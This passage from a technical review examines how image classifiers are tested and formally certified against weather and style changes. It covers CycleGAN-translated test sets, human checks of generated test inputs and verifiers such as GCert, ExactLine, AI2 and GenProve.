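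*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested models on objects reduced to white silhouettes on black. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at naming Pokémon characters fell from 78.2 to 23.0 per cent, GPT-4.1's from 79.0 to 49.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65.1 to 53.1. The paper calls this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff", but a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every line inside the outline, so the loss of texture may not be the cause. The size of the drop also depends on the objects. For 16 open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 41.4 to 6.2 per cent on a set of ImageNet classes, but only from 47.5 to 46.5 on thin objects, which can be identified largely from their outlines.

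## Comparing translated images with real photographs

Testers use images translated to show rain in place of photographs taken in real rain. For this to work, the translated images must look like real rain, and their labels must still be correct after translation. Classifiers must also score about the same on them as on the real photographs, or at least rank in the same order.

A test set can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Rainy pictures can look flawless but have the wrong labels because the translator turned lorries into buses. Agnihotri and colleagues found that tests with artificial snow can rank networks well even when the snow looks wrong to a person. Testers most want to know whether scores on translated images agree with scores on real photographs, but measuring this takes labelled photographs of the real condition, and a tester with plenty of those would have little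 need for a translator. Researchers therefore measure agreement for conditions where such photographs exist, and testers have to hope that it holds for others.

### Three measures of appearance

To compute FID, a program passes two collections of pictures through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of features. For a single feature with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in one collection and μ₂ and σ₂ in the other, the distance is

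(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real rain, but mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in translated rain, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The full FID formula covers all the features and also compares how they vary together. FID does not compare each translated picture with its original, so a translator that swaps lorries and buses can have a perfect FID, for the same reason that it can have zero adversarial loss.

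LPIPS compares two individual pictures by measuring how their features differ at each position and averaging the results. To score a translated image this way, a tester needs a real photograph of the same scene in the target condition, which is rarely available for weather. Even with such a photograph, a missing pedestrian who covered one per cent of the picture affects few of the positions in the average, while a slight exposure error affects all of them.

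Gram-matrix distance compares textures. For each pair of channels in a network, the program multiplies their values at every position and averages the products. If one channel is (1, 0, 2) and the other is (0, 1, 2), the average is (0 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 1.33. Rearranging the positions in both channels in the same way leaves that number unchanged. The measure is therefore useful for comparing grain, colour and contrast, but it is a poor test of whether an object is still in one piece.

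None of the three measures uses a label or the network under test. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) compared such measures with the errors of driving networks, using CycleGAN and pix2pix translations of simulated scenes that had real counterparts. The measures were only weakly related to the errors.

### One CycleGAN for each camera setting

The most extensive comparison of CycleGAN's output with real photographs concerns cameras and lighting, not weather. It builds on ImageNet-ES (ES stands for environment and sensor), a dataset of 202,000 images that Baek, Park and colleagues made for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They used a real camera to rephotograph existing ImageNet pictures under many settings, in a testbed where they could control the light. Every image has a known label, and the same picture appears under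 many conditions. Because the camera photographed pictures rather than the original objects, switching off the lamp could darken a picture but not change the shadows in it.

Kim, Baek and Kim, in *ImageNet-sES* (2026), tried to reproduce 128 lighting and camera conditions with CycleGAN. Each condition combines a lamp that is on or off with one of four settings each for ISO (sensor amplification, which adds noise when high), shutter speed and aperture. Shutter speeds range from 0.4 seconds to 1/1250 of a second. For each condition, they trained a separate, standard CycleGAN on 200 ordinary pictures, one per class, and 200 photographs taken under that condition. They then applied each CycleGAN to 800 other pictures, producing 102,400 translated images in total.

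The translated images scored well on appearance. FID between the translated and real collections was 10.57. Mean LPIPS was 0.2286, with most conditions below 0.3, and the Gram-matrix distances were close to zero. The translators reproduced the burnt-out highlights of long exposures and the noise of high ISO settings.

These scores are hard to interpret because Kim, Baek and Kim give none for the untranslated pictures. The translated images and the real photographs show the same 800 scenes, which lowers FID regardless of how well the translators work, and under a mild setting the untranslated picture may already be close to the real photograph. Kim, Baek and Kim also computed FID on all 128 conditions together, so the score could have been the same even if the translator for a dark condition had produced bright pictures and the one for a bright condition had produced dark pictures. They computed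 LPIPS on matching pairs within each condition, so it does not have this weakness.

The translated pictures and ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted images, were both compared with real photographs using UMAP, a method that arranges a network's features on a flat map. In the published maps, the centre of the translated pictures is four to six times closer to the centre of the real photographs than the centre of ImageNet-C is, and a ratio of up to 18 appears in the text. UMAP is better at keeping neighbours together than at preserving distances, so the overlap on the maps is more informative than the ratios.

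### What the training results support

Most of the other evidence in *ImageNet-sES* concerns training. Kim, Baek and Kim fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 800 pictures. In some runs, they replaced half of these with translated pictures or with real photographs from ImageNet-ES. They tested each network on real photographs taken under 54 conditions that neither the translators nor the classifiers had trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each row adds further alterations to the training pictures.

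| Alterations during training | No camera effects | Half translated | Half real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 49.63 | 54.68 | 55.46 |
| Colour changes added | 49.95 | 54.05 | 53.92 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment added | 49.60 | 53.72 | 54.58 |

Translated pictures raised accuracy by 4.09 to 5.05 points over the 49.63 per cent at the top left of the table, and real photographs raised it by 4.29 to 5.83 points. Translation gave most of the benefit of real photographs. The table has no error bars, so the differences of less than a point between the last two columns could be due to chance.

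Kim, Baek and Kim repeated the experiment with a more varied collection and trained 384 translators for it. The test was much harder, with a starting accuracy of only 12.32 per cent. Translated pictures raised accuracy by 3.36 to 4.41 percentage points, and real photographs raised it by 4.54 to 5.53. In two of the three rows, translated pictures fell further short of real photographs than before, so the translators may have been less faithful under the more varied conditions.

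Translated pictures help less with other kinds of image than the headline figures suggest. On ImageNet-C, the best network trained with translated pictures gained 7.06 points, but AugMix, DeepAugment and the colour changes alone gave 6.84 of those points. In the more varied experiment, adding translated pictures to otherwise identical training gained between one and two points.

Kim, Baek and Kim also applied the original translators, without retraining, to 10,000 small pictures from a collection called CIFAR-100. On a corrupted version of that collection, accuracy changed as follows:

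| Alterations during training | Without translated pictures | With translated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 35.17 | 36.73 |
| Colour changes added | 40.21 | 41.18 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment added | 37.07 | 36.18 |

The paper emphasises a gain of 6.01 points, from 35.17 to 41.18, but the colour changes alone account for 5.04 of those points. With the strongest alterations, the translated pictures made results slightly worse. The CIFAR-100 pictures have no real counterparts photographed under these camera settings, so the experiment cannot show whether the translated effects were accurate. For driving scenes, the only evidence is example pictures.

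When the translators failed, they typically either changed the image too little or introduced false colours. Some images with too little change are acceptable in a training set, but in a test they make a classifier look more robust than it is.

A gain from training on pictures is weak evidence that they are suitable for testing. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on photographs repainted in random styles made networks more robust to snow and fog, although a repainted photograph looks nothing like snow. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to add out-of-place objects, such as elephants and sofas, to street scenes, and measured how well segmentation networks detected them. They then selected 656 of the 23,040 pictures that looked especially realistic. The networks' scores on the selected pictures had a correlation of around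 0.8 with their scores on real photographs, and the correlation was somewhat weaker for the full set. But when the pictures were used for training, there was no clear difference between the selected pictures and the full set.

Training a network on translated images can still reveal whether their content survived translation. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) trained CycleGAN on 5,361 simulated and 6,639 real images to make simulated views from a small car look real. The researchers first judged the results by eye. They then trained a network on the translated images to predict how far the car was from the centre of its lane, and tested it on real images. If CycleGAN had regularly moved the lane, the training labels would have been wrong and the network should have failed. Occasional errors could still have averaged out during training, so the test might have missed them.

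### The comparison that ImageNet-sES leaves out

Each translator in *ImageNet-sES* was trained on two image collections that showed the same 200 scenes. CycleGAN did not receive the pairing, but no class or object was more common in one collection than in the other, so the adversarial loss did not reward adding or removing anything. A tester who collects clear and rainy photographs on different drives cannot count on this balance, so the results describe a favourable case. A paired method such as pix2pix would also have been an option, since matching pairs were available.

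Kim, Baek and Kim do not report how one fixed classifier scores on the translated and real versions of the same condition, although they have what they need to measure this. Running an ordinary ResNet-50 on both versions of the 800 scenes would give two accuracies for each of the 128 conditions. If the classifier scored 45 per cent on the translated pictures for a dark setting but 20 per cent on the real photographs, the translator would be making that setting too easy.

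The same data would allow a stricter check that compares failures picture by picture. Suppose a classifier fails on 20 of 100 real photographs and on 20 of their 100 translated counterparts, so its accuracy is 80 per cent on both sets. If the same 20 scenes fail in both, each translated failure correctly predicts a real one. If the failures are unrelated, only about four scenes will fail in both versions, and a developer who studies the translated failures will mostly be studying errors caused by the translation. The night tests by Hashemi and colleagues could not include this check because the translated and real pictures showed different scenes.

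### Failures that people reject

Labels need a separate check, and the most direct one is to ask people. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had people check the labels for five programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal codes of a generative network, and DeepJanus redraws digits as adjustable outlines. None of them uses CycleGAN, but like translation tests, they assume that the changed image keeps its original label.

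Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the task. The table shows the results for house numbers (SVHN), where every image started as a 5. An image is valid if people could recognise it as some house number. The last column gives the share of valid images that people still labelled as a 5.

| Program | What it alters | Valid | Label kept |
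|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Generator's code | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's code | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Outlines | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's images were convincing house numbers, but most had turned into other digits, so the classifier may have read many of them correctly. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, people judged nearly all the images from the two programs that alter a generator's code to be valid, yet only 58 and 54 per cent kept their label. Images kept their label more often on ImageNet, at 83 to 100 per cent of valid images, but Riccio and Tonella used only 20 ImageNet images per program, all of which started as images of pizza. These percentages also leave out images on which the two people judging them disagreed about validity, including about a quarter of the house numbers and half of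 Sinvad's ImageNet images.

Newer generators reduce the problem on some tasks. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same search method with several kinds of generator and had 364 people check the results. The table shows how many apparent failures each search found with its larger step size, and how many remained after people removed invalid images and images whose label had changed.

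| Task | GAN: found | GAN: confirmed | Diffusion: found | Diffusion: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96 | 42 | 87 | 12 |
| House numbers | 83 | 15 | 95 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 69 | 5 | 87 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 85 | 23 | 87 | 46 |
| Pizza | 99 | 44 | 73 | 63 |

Across the five tasks, people confirmed 30 per cent of the GAN's failures and 38 per cent of the diffusion model's. The diffusion model did better on photographs of objects and worse on digits. The counts are strict because they exclude images if the two judges disagreed about their validity.

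These rates don't apply directly to a translator that adds rain to every photograph without searching for failures. Both studies included only images that had already fooled the classifier, and a search that rewards wrong answers will also find images whose correct answer has changed. But even without a search, a few bad translations can make up a large share of the failures. Suppose a translator changes the class in 2 of 100 pictures, and the classifier gives the right label for what those two now show. If it also makes real mistakes on 5 of the other 98, the tester counts seven failures, two of them false. Checking only the failures is quick, but it misses any picture that changed class while the classifier kept giving the old label.

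Automatic checks are a poor substitute for people in judging generated images. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that each use a network trained to reconstruct the classifier's training images, and reject any picture the network reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including some that people considered meaningless. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them. A validator trained on clear roads might reject good translations to rain for the same reason, since they are meant to look different from the training data. The CNS-Bench filter by Dünkel and colleagues checks for the object's class instead.

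### Agreement between synthetic and real scores

Loiseau and colleagues measured agreement directly, using 40 segmentation networks trained only on clear-weather street scenes from Cityscapes. They scored each network on real photographs of bad weather and night from the ACDC dataset, and on synthetic images of the same conditions. Their own method used Stable Diffusion to generate a new street scene from each Cityscapes label map, with a prompt ending in a phrase such as "in snow". They also tried TSIT, a GAN-based image translator trained on real images of the target condition. TSIT is the closest of their methods to CycleGAN. The table gives the correlation between the networks' synthetic and real scores.

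| Source of the test pictures | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSIT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

With 40 networks, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.92, so most differences between the generators are too small to interpret. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the networks are variants of one another.

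A correlation also needs a baseline, since a good network tends to do well on any pictures. Loiseau and colleagues used the networks' scores on unaltered Cityscapes photographs. These scores predicted the ranking on real night photographs poorly, with a correlation less than half that for Stable Diffusion 1.5's night images. For fog, they predicted the real ranking about as well as that model's foggy images did, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

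The study also shows that FID can predict agreement poorly. TSIT's night pictures had an FID of 254.2 against real night photographs, worse than the unaltered daytime scenes' 236.5, but were far better for ranking the networks. In fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a better FID than the simulator (163.3 versus 182.8) but a lower correlation. Loiseau and colleagues attribute the high FIDs to differences in street layout between Cityscapes and ACDC, which are unrelated to the weather.

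Agnihotri and colleagues also used ACDC for their comparison with hand-written effects. Each network's average score over all 15 effects had a correlation of 0.759 with its score on the real photographs. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice over the scene, predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did (correlations of 0.680 and 0.349). Loiseau and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.70 for artificial fog from the same family of effects. The two studies used different sets of networks, and perhaps different effect strengths, so a correlation from one study may not hold for another tester's candidate networks.

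Scores on translated images can be inaccurate even when they correlate perfectly with scores on real photographs. If three networks score 60, 50 and 40 per cent in real rain and 80, 75 and 70 per cent in translated rain, the correlation is exactly 1. A buyer who requires 70 per cent would accept all three on the translated test, but none would meet the requirement in real rain. *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) found that image translators increased the correlation between offline tests of driving systems, which use fixed images, and tests in a simulator. That can reduce the amount of simulation needed, but it does not show that either kind of test gives the scores the systems would get on a real road.

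Scores on translated images and real photographs may also disagree if some of the candidates trained on synthetic pictures. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model described 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and another drew a new picture from each description. A classifier could separate the real and synthetic pictures with very high confidence, although people find this hard. Networks trained only on the synthetic pictures could do poorly on real photographs without any sign of it in their synthetic test scores. The 40 networks in the segmentation study had all trained on real photographs, so their high correlations don't show that the test is reliable for a classifier that learned to recognize rain from the same translator used to make its test images.

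## Certifying a classifier along a path of style change

A test on translated images covers only the images the tester makes, however closely they match real weather. GCert (Yuan et al., USENIX Security 2023) covers every strength of style change from 0 up to a chosen limit by treating the translator as part of the network under test.

### Turning a range of strengths into a line segment

Earlier certification methods started from a set of changed images. Yuan and colleagues sort the changes by the kind of set they produce. Simple changes to pixel values produce a set that a verifier can represent exactly. Rotation and blur have formulas but produce curved sets, which verifiers had to replace with larger, simpler ones. Style changes have no formula, so earlier methods had no set to start from.

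GCert avoids the problem by describing the generator's input instead of its images. For a style change, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a translator G with the cycle loss and a second input for the strength δ.
2. Choose a photograph x and a maximum strength δ_max. With x fixed, only δ can vary, so the inputs form a line segment from 0 to δ_max.
3. Feed G's output directly into the classifier h. The two now form a single network, h∘G, that takes a strength and returns a score for each label.
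4. Use an existing verifier to follow the segment through the layers of h∘G and check whether the original label has the highest score all the way along.

For changes such as closing a person's eyes, G is an ordinary generator. A list of numbers z represents the photograph and a direction v represents the change, so G(z + δv) shows the eyes closing as δ grows. The inputs to G again form a line segment.

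The images may still trace a curve, but the curve now arises inside the network, where verifiers can already handle it. GCert relies on three existing verifiers: ExactLine, AI2 and GenProve.

### How a ReLU bends the segment

Convolutions and fully connected layers only multiply values by fixed weights and add them up, so they turn a straight segment into another straight segment. The verifier therefore only needs to compute the two endpoints. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which bends the segment wherever a neuron's value changes sign.

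The path bends where a neuron's value before the ReLU crosses zero. If that value is q at the start of a segment and r at the end, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this to build ExactLine, which cuts the segment at every crossing, passes the pieces to the next layer and repeats. The whole network computes a linear function on each of the final pieces.

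Suppose a two-pixel picture x = (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 0.6) when fully translated. If the path between them is straight, the picture at strength δ is (0.8 − 0.4δ, 0.2 + 0.4δ). Suppose also that the classifier keeps its label as long as the score ReLU(p₁ − p₂) − 0.2 is positive, where p₁ and p₂ are the pixel values.

| δ | Picture | p₁ − p₂ | After the ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
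| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The difference p₁ − p₂ starts at 0.6 and ends at −0.2, so it crosses zero at −0.6/(−0.2 − 0.6) = 0.75. ExactLine cuts the path into two pieces at that point. On the first piece, the score falls steadily from 0.4 to −0.2 and reaches zero at δ = 0.5. On the second, it stays at −0.2. The classifier therefore gets a yes-or-no certificate for any limit below 0.5, and a quantitative certificate of 50 per cent for the whole path.

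Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that sampling can miss changes in a network's output. They took a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision and varied the distance to an approaching aircraft along a line. ExactLine found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised a weak one. A plot of sampled distances on the same line did not show that stretch.

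### Why a segment is cheap, and when it stops being cheap

Each neuron's input can cross zero at most once along a straight piece, so a layer of d neurons cuts each piece into at most d + 1 smaller ones, and l layers produce at most on the order of d^l pieces. For methods that work on whole regions of the input space, Sotoudeh and Thakur give an upper bound of (2^d)^l, because each neuron could be on or off in every combination. With three layers of 100 neurons, the bounds are about a million pieces for a segment and 10^90 for a region. Yuan and colleagues argue that their method needs a moderate amount of computation because the input to h∘G is a segment.

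The bound on the number of segments is polynomial only if the number of layers is fixed. With ten layers of 100 neurons, it is 10^20. ExactLine is still practical because most neurons never change sign along a given line. It often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

Adding a generator makes the task harder. Mirman and colleagues tried the exact method on a face generator with 74,128 neurons whose output fed into a 24,676-neuron network that detects attributes such as baldness. The method frequently ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. They expect better generators to cut the path into more pieces, because the images along it form a more intricate curve.

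The low compute requirement also depends on changing one attribute at a time. Varying rain and darkness together would produce a two-dimensional set of images, and certificates for rain alone and darkness alone would not cover the combinations.

### Over-approximation with AI2

A verifier can save work by tracking a simpler shape that is certain to contain the true set. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) adapted this idea from abstract interpretation, a long-established way of analysing computer programs. The verifier issues a certificate if every point in the shape keeps the label, because every point in the true set then keeps it too. If some point in the shape loses the label, the verifier issues no certificate, because it can't tell whether that point belongs to the true set.

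Suppose a second classifier has the score ReLU(p₁ + p₂) − 0.9 on the same two-pixel path. As one pixel darkens, the other brightens by the same amount, so the sum is always 1 and the score is always 0.1. A verifier that keeps a separate interval for each pixel records only that p₁ is between 0.4 and 0.8 and p₂ is between 0.2 and 0.6. From these intervals, the sum could be anything from 0.6 to 1.4, and the score anything from −0.3 to 0.5. The verifier cannot certify the classifier because the intervals also allow pictures that are not on the path, such as (0.4, 0.2).

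A zonotope, a shape that captures how values vary together, avoids this error. It represents the pixels as p₁ = 0.6 − 0.2e and p₂ = 0.4 + 0.2e, where e is the same number in both, between −1 and 1. The e terms cancel in the sum, so the verifier finds the correct score of 0.1. A straight segment is itself a zonotope, so the representation is exact until a ReLU bends the segment.

A zonotope can't represent the bend in a ReLU exactly. Suppose the classifier's score is ReLU(t) − 0.5t + 0.04, where t = p₁ − p₂ runs from 0.6 to −0.2 along the path. The score's true minimum is 0.04, at t = 0. A common zonotope rule replaces ReLU(t) with the band between 0.75t and 0.75t + 0.15. At the lower edge of the band, the score is 0.25t + 0.04, which falls to −0.01 at t = −0.2. The classifier is robust along the whole path because its true score stays positive, but the verifier does not certify it because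 the lower bound is negative. In a deep network, this approximation error can build up from layer to layer.

Mirman and colleagues found that two zonotope methods could not prove anything useful about paths through a generator of handwritten digits. Zonotopes are convex, so a zonotope containing two pictures also contains every blend of them. For a face that turns from left to right, the halfway blend is a double exposure with two noses. The verifier has to show that the classifier classifies this double exposure correctly, even though the generator never produces it.

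### Bounds on shares with GenProve

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, a method designed for such paths. GenProve keeps some pieces of the chain exact and merges runs of short pieces into boxes to limit memory use. Each piece or box is weighted by the share of the path it represents.

The earlier example, with its proved share of 0.6, shows how the merging works. The path starts as four pieces with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU cuts two of them in half, which makes six. GenProve merges the first five into one box with a weight of 0.6 and keeps the last piece exact. Every point in the box keeps its label, so at least 0.6 of the path does. The verifier could raise this figure by computing where on the last piece the label changes.

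The lower bound adds up the boxes that lie entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary and the parts of the exact pieces that keep the label. The upper bound also includes boxes that straddle the boundary, since the path inside them could be on either side.

Mirman and colleagues tested an earlier version on 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes. One of their generators was a CycleGAN that they had modified to translate between faces and random codes. For that generator, the method computed bounds with an average gap below 0.002 in under 30 seconds. The researchers also tried to reach the same precision by sampling, with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the sampling often hit its 60-second limit.

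They then added a moustache to one face and proved that 30 of the detector's 40 attributes did not change anywhere on the path. For the attribute "no beard", the answer stayed the same on a share of the path between 0.83522 and 0.83528. These bounds are narrow, but they don't show whether the answer should have stayed the same. A moustache alone shouldn't change it, but the generator may have also drawn some stubble, which could.

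GCert's released code uses the same program for exact and quantitative certificates. According to *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, turning off the merging in GenProve gives ExactLine.

### Rain and fog on 500 road scenes

For driving, Yuan and colleagues used AI2 to certify a network on 500 road images. The table gives the percentage of images for which AI2 proved that the label stays the same at every strength up to δ_max.

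| Weather | δ_max = 0.2 | δ_max = 0.5 | δ_max = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 96.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

(Four of these percentages do not correspond to a whole number of images out of 500, so they may be averages over several runs.)

These figures are lower bounds on the share of robust images. AI2 could not certify 29.1 per cent of the images for rain up to strength 0.8. For each of these, either the network changes its label somewhere on the path, or AI2's shape grew too large to prove that it doesn't. The figures fall from left to right for the same two reasons. A longer path makes a label change more likely, and it also makes more neurons change sign, which loosens the bounds.

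Ordinary testing could lower the upper bound on the share of robust images. If a tester tried 100 strengths on every uncertified image and found label changes in 15 per cent of the 500 images, the true share would lie between 70.9 and 85 per cent. Without such a test, a reader cannot tell whether images went uncertified because the network is fragile or because the verifier is imprecise.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between rain and fog. At a strength of 0.8, the gap of 9.2 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 500 images. But fog changes nearly every pixel, so its paths may be longer and AI2's bounds may be looser. Equal strengths also don't mean equally bad weather, since δ has no physical unit.

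The test also stops at δ = 0.8, short of full strength. On a straight path, even the most distant objects still have at least a fifth of their contrast at that point. The weather effects come from GCert's hand-written filters.

AI2 certified many road scenes, even though zonotopes could prove nothing useful about the digit generator. A likely reason is that GCert's continuity loss pushes the generator towards a straight path between the clear and foggy pictures. A straight path already contains the blends of the two pictures, so enclosing it in a convex shape adds no double exposures.

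### Faces, brushstrokes and rotations

Yuan and colleagues also compared kinds of change on a face-recognition network, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. They used quantitative certificates, so they could compare shares of a path even when the network's answer changed partway along it.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that geometric changes such as rotation are "not a major concern" for this network. Painting styles and weather filters did more harm, which they connect with image classifiers' reliance on texture. Changes to one part of the face, especially the eyes, could also do a lot of damage. GCert confines a change to the eyes by marking a rectangle around them and removing from the direction v whatever would alter the rest of the picture.

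The ranking depends on how far each change goes, and no common scale relates degrees of rotation to strength of brushwork. A larger maximum angle could make rotation look worse. The texture explanation is also only one possibility. A strong painting style can hide the features that distinguish two people, in which case "not the same person" may be a reasonable answer.

Even for a single change, the share of the path on which the label stays the same depends on how the tester numbers the strengths. In the two-pixel example, that share is 50 per cent. If the tester renumbers the same pictures with a new strength s, where δ = s², the label stays the same until s = √0.5, or about 71 per cent of the new scale. Both figures are correct for the same pictures and classifier. A quantitative certificate therefore gives the probability that a classifier will work on a rainy day only if the strengths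 follow the distribution of real rain.

### Where complete certification was shown

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues describe GCert as the first method to enable complete certification with a moderate amount of computation for changes such as weather filters and style transfer. They demonstrated complete certification on simpler, geometric changes to MNIST's handwritten digits. In these tests, convolutional networks were more robust than fully connected ones, deeper networks were more robust than shallower ones, and training on altered images also improved robustness.

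In the geometric experiment, Yuan and colleagues say that a generator can learn rotations of up to 30 degrees from digits rotated by 30 degrees, without training on the angles in between, because continuity fills in the rest. But if the continuity loss were exactly zero, a 7 halfway between upright and 30 degrees would be a faint double image, not a 7 tilted by 15 degrees. Training only approximates zero loss, so the generator may still produce proper rotations, but that depends on what it learned, not on the continuity loss.

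CycleGAN's design is an obstacle to complete certification for weather and painting styles. ExactLine needs a piecewise linear network, and in their overview of generators, Yuan and colleagues mark two early designs, DCGAN and WGAN, as piecewise linear, but not CycleGAN.

The obstacles, described earlier, are instance normalization and the hyperbolic tangent at the end of the standard translator. For example, suppose a channel has the values (0, δ, 1) at three positions, which trace a straight segment as δ increases. After instance normalization, the middle value is about −0.71 at δ = 0 and exactly 0 at δ = 0.5. If the path were still straight, the value at δ = 0.25 would be about −0.35, but it is about −0.39. Normalization has turned the segment into a curve that can't be divided into a finite number of straight pieces.

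Batch normalization would avoid part of this problem. After training, it uses a stored mean and standard deviation instead of computing them from the current picture, so it only scales and shifts each channel. *BatchNorm operator bounds (IBP + affine)* gives exact bounds for this operation. It is part of TorchLean, a system for machine-checked proofs about neural networks.

The code does not show which route GCert took. *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* lists changes to GenProve's batch normalization module but does not mention instance normalization. For styles, it refers users to the official CycleGAN code, where instance normalization is standard. The basic test in the artifact appendix by Yuan and colleagues starts training a generator for geometric changes, so it does not reproduce a weather certificate.

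AI2 does not need a piecewise linear network, because it can enclose a smooth curve in a larger shape. GCert runs AI2 through ERAN, a verifier from SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. ERAN supports convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and max-pooling layers. The hyperbolic tangent therefore does not prevent the driving certificates, but instance normalization is not on that list. Either the driving translator did not use instance normalization, or Yuan and colleagues handled it in a way they did not document.

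### When the verifier can do without the translator

The continuity loss offers a way to avoid this problem. A perfect score on that loss would imply that the path from x to its full translation is straight, so the picture at strength δ would be a blend of the two endpoints. A tester could then run G once to get the full translation and use the verifier to follow the segment between the two fixed pictures through h alone.

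With networks the size of those Mirman and colleagues used, this would reduce the number of neurons the verifier has to handle from 98,804 to 24,676. Instance normalization and the hyperbolic tangent no longer matter because G is outside the proof. If h is a ReLU network, ExactLine can give a complete certificate for fog or brushwork, as promised in the abstract.

The second picture can therefore come from any source, such as a diffusion model, an artist, or a camera that photographed the same street on a foggy day. For GCert's weather changes, the tester could apply the hand-written fog filter directly instead of using the learned generator. The certificate would still be valid, but it would clearly be about blends of two pictures, and the claim that it covers a learned range of weather would be harder to defend.

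If G's pictures stray from the blend, a certificate for the blend does not cover them. A verifier could allow for this by certifying a tube around the segment, for example one where each pixel may differ by up to 0.02. But a tube has as many dimensions as the picture has pixel values, so the argument that makes segments fast to certify no longer applies, and someone would still have to prove that G's pictures stay inside the tube.

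The translator therefore belongs in the proof only if its path bends. A bent path could represent light rain better than a blend does, but it also requires the most pieces in the exact method and causes convex shapes to include the most irrelevant images.

### What a certificate proves

A successful run of a sound verifier proves that the classifier h gives G(x, δ) the same label for every strength δ from 0 to δ_max. The proof applies only to that photograph x, that classifier, and the translator G with its trained weights. If G changes x even at strength 0, the tester also has to run h once on x to check that it gets the same label.

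Yuan and colleagues want the stronger conclusion that the classifier is robust to the named change. Their argument requires the segment to correspond to all the changed images between the two ends and no others, so G must have two properties. Continuity means the picture changes gradually with the strength, at a rate below some constant C. Independence means moving along the segment produces only the intended change.

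Training encourages continuity but does not guarantee it. Yuan and colleagues estimated C on 10,000 inputs, which gives good evidence about typical inputs but does not prove a limit for every input. The statement about h∘G does not depend on C, because the verifier analyses G's actual layers. If the picture changes abruptly near δ = 0.4, the certificate covers that change. A large C only makes the strength scale uneven and harder to interpret.

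Independence is the less certain assumption for translated styles. Even when only δ varies, G may change the image's content as well as the weather. Like the cycle loss, the continuity loss does not prevent this, since a blend that gradually turns a lorry into a bus has zero continuity loss.

Each certified driving image has its own proof, but the 70.9 per cent for rain describes only the 500 images tested. If those 500 were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for new images of the same kind would run from about 67 to 75 per cent. None of the driving figures covers photographs of real rain, because every proof concerns images that G generated.

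Yuan and colleagues advise users to retrain GCert's generator when it has not learned a change. This works if a car maker knows that its generator was not trained on sleet and can collect pictures of it. It doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include. The old certificates also apply only to the old generator, so the car maker would have to certify every photograph again after retraining.

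## Other ways to certify against learned image changes

GCert's certificate covers one version of the rain at each strength. A generator that takes several numbers instead of one can also vary where the drops fall or how dark the sky is, and a verifier can try to cover all of these versions at once. Another approach replaces the classifier's single prediction with a vote over its predictions on many randomly changed copies of the image, which makes proofs possible for much larger networks.

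### Learning a set of changes from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train their generator on matched pairs, such as two photographs of the same room under different lights. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder receives both pictures and outputs a code z, a list of numbers that describes the change. A decoder G receives only the original x and the code, and has to reproduce the changed picture. A third network predicts from x alone which codes are likely, and the training loss keeps the encoder's codes close to that prediction. After training, the set of changed versions of x is

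S(x) = {G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}

where z is the distance from the predicted average code, in predicted standard deviations, and r is a limit that the user chooses.

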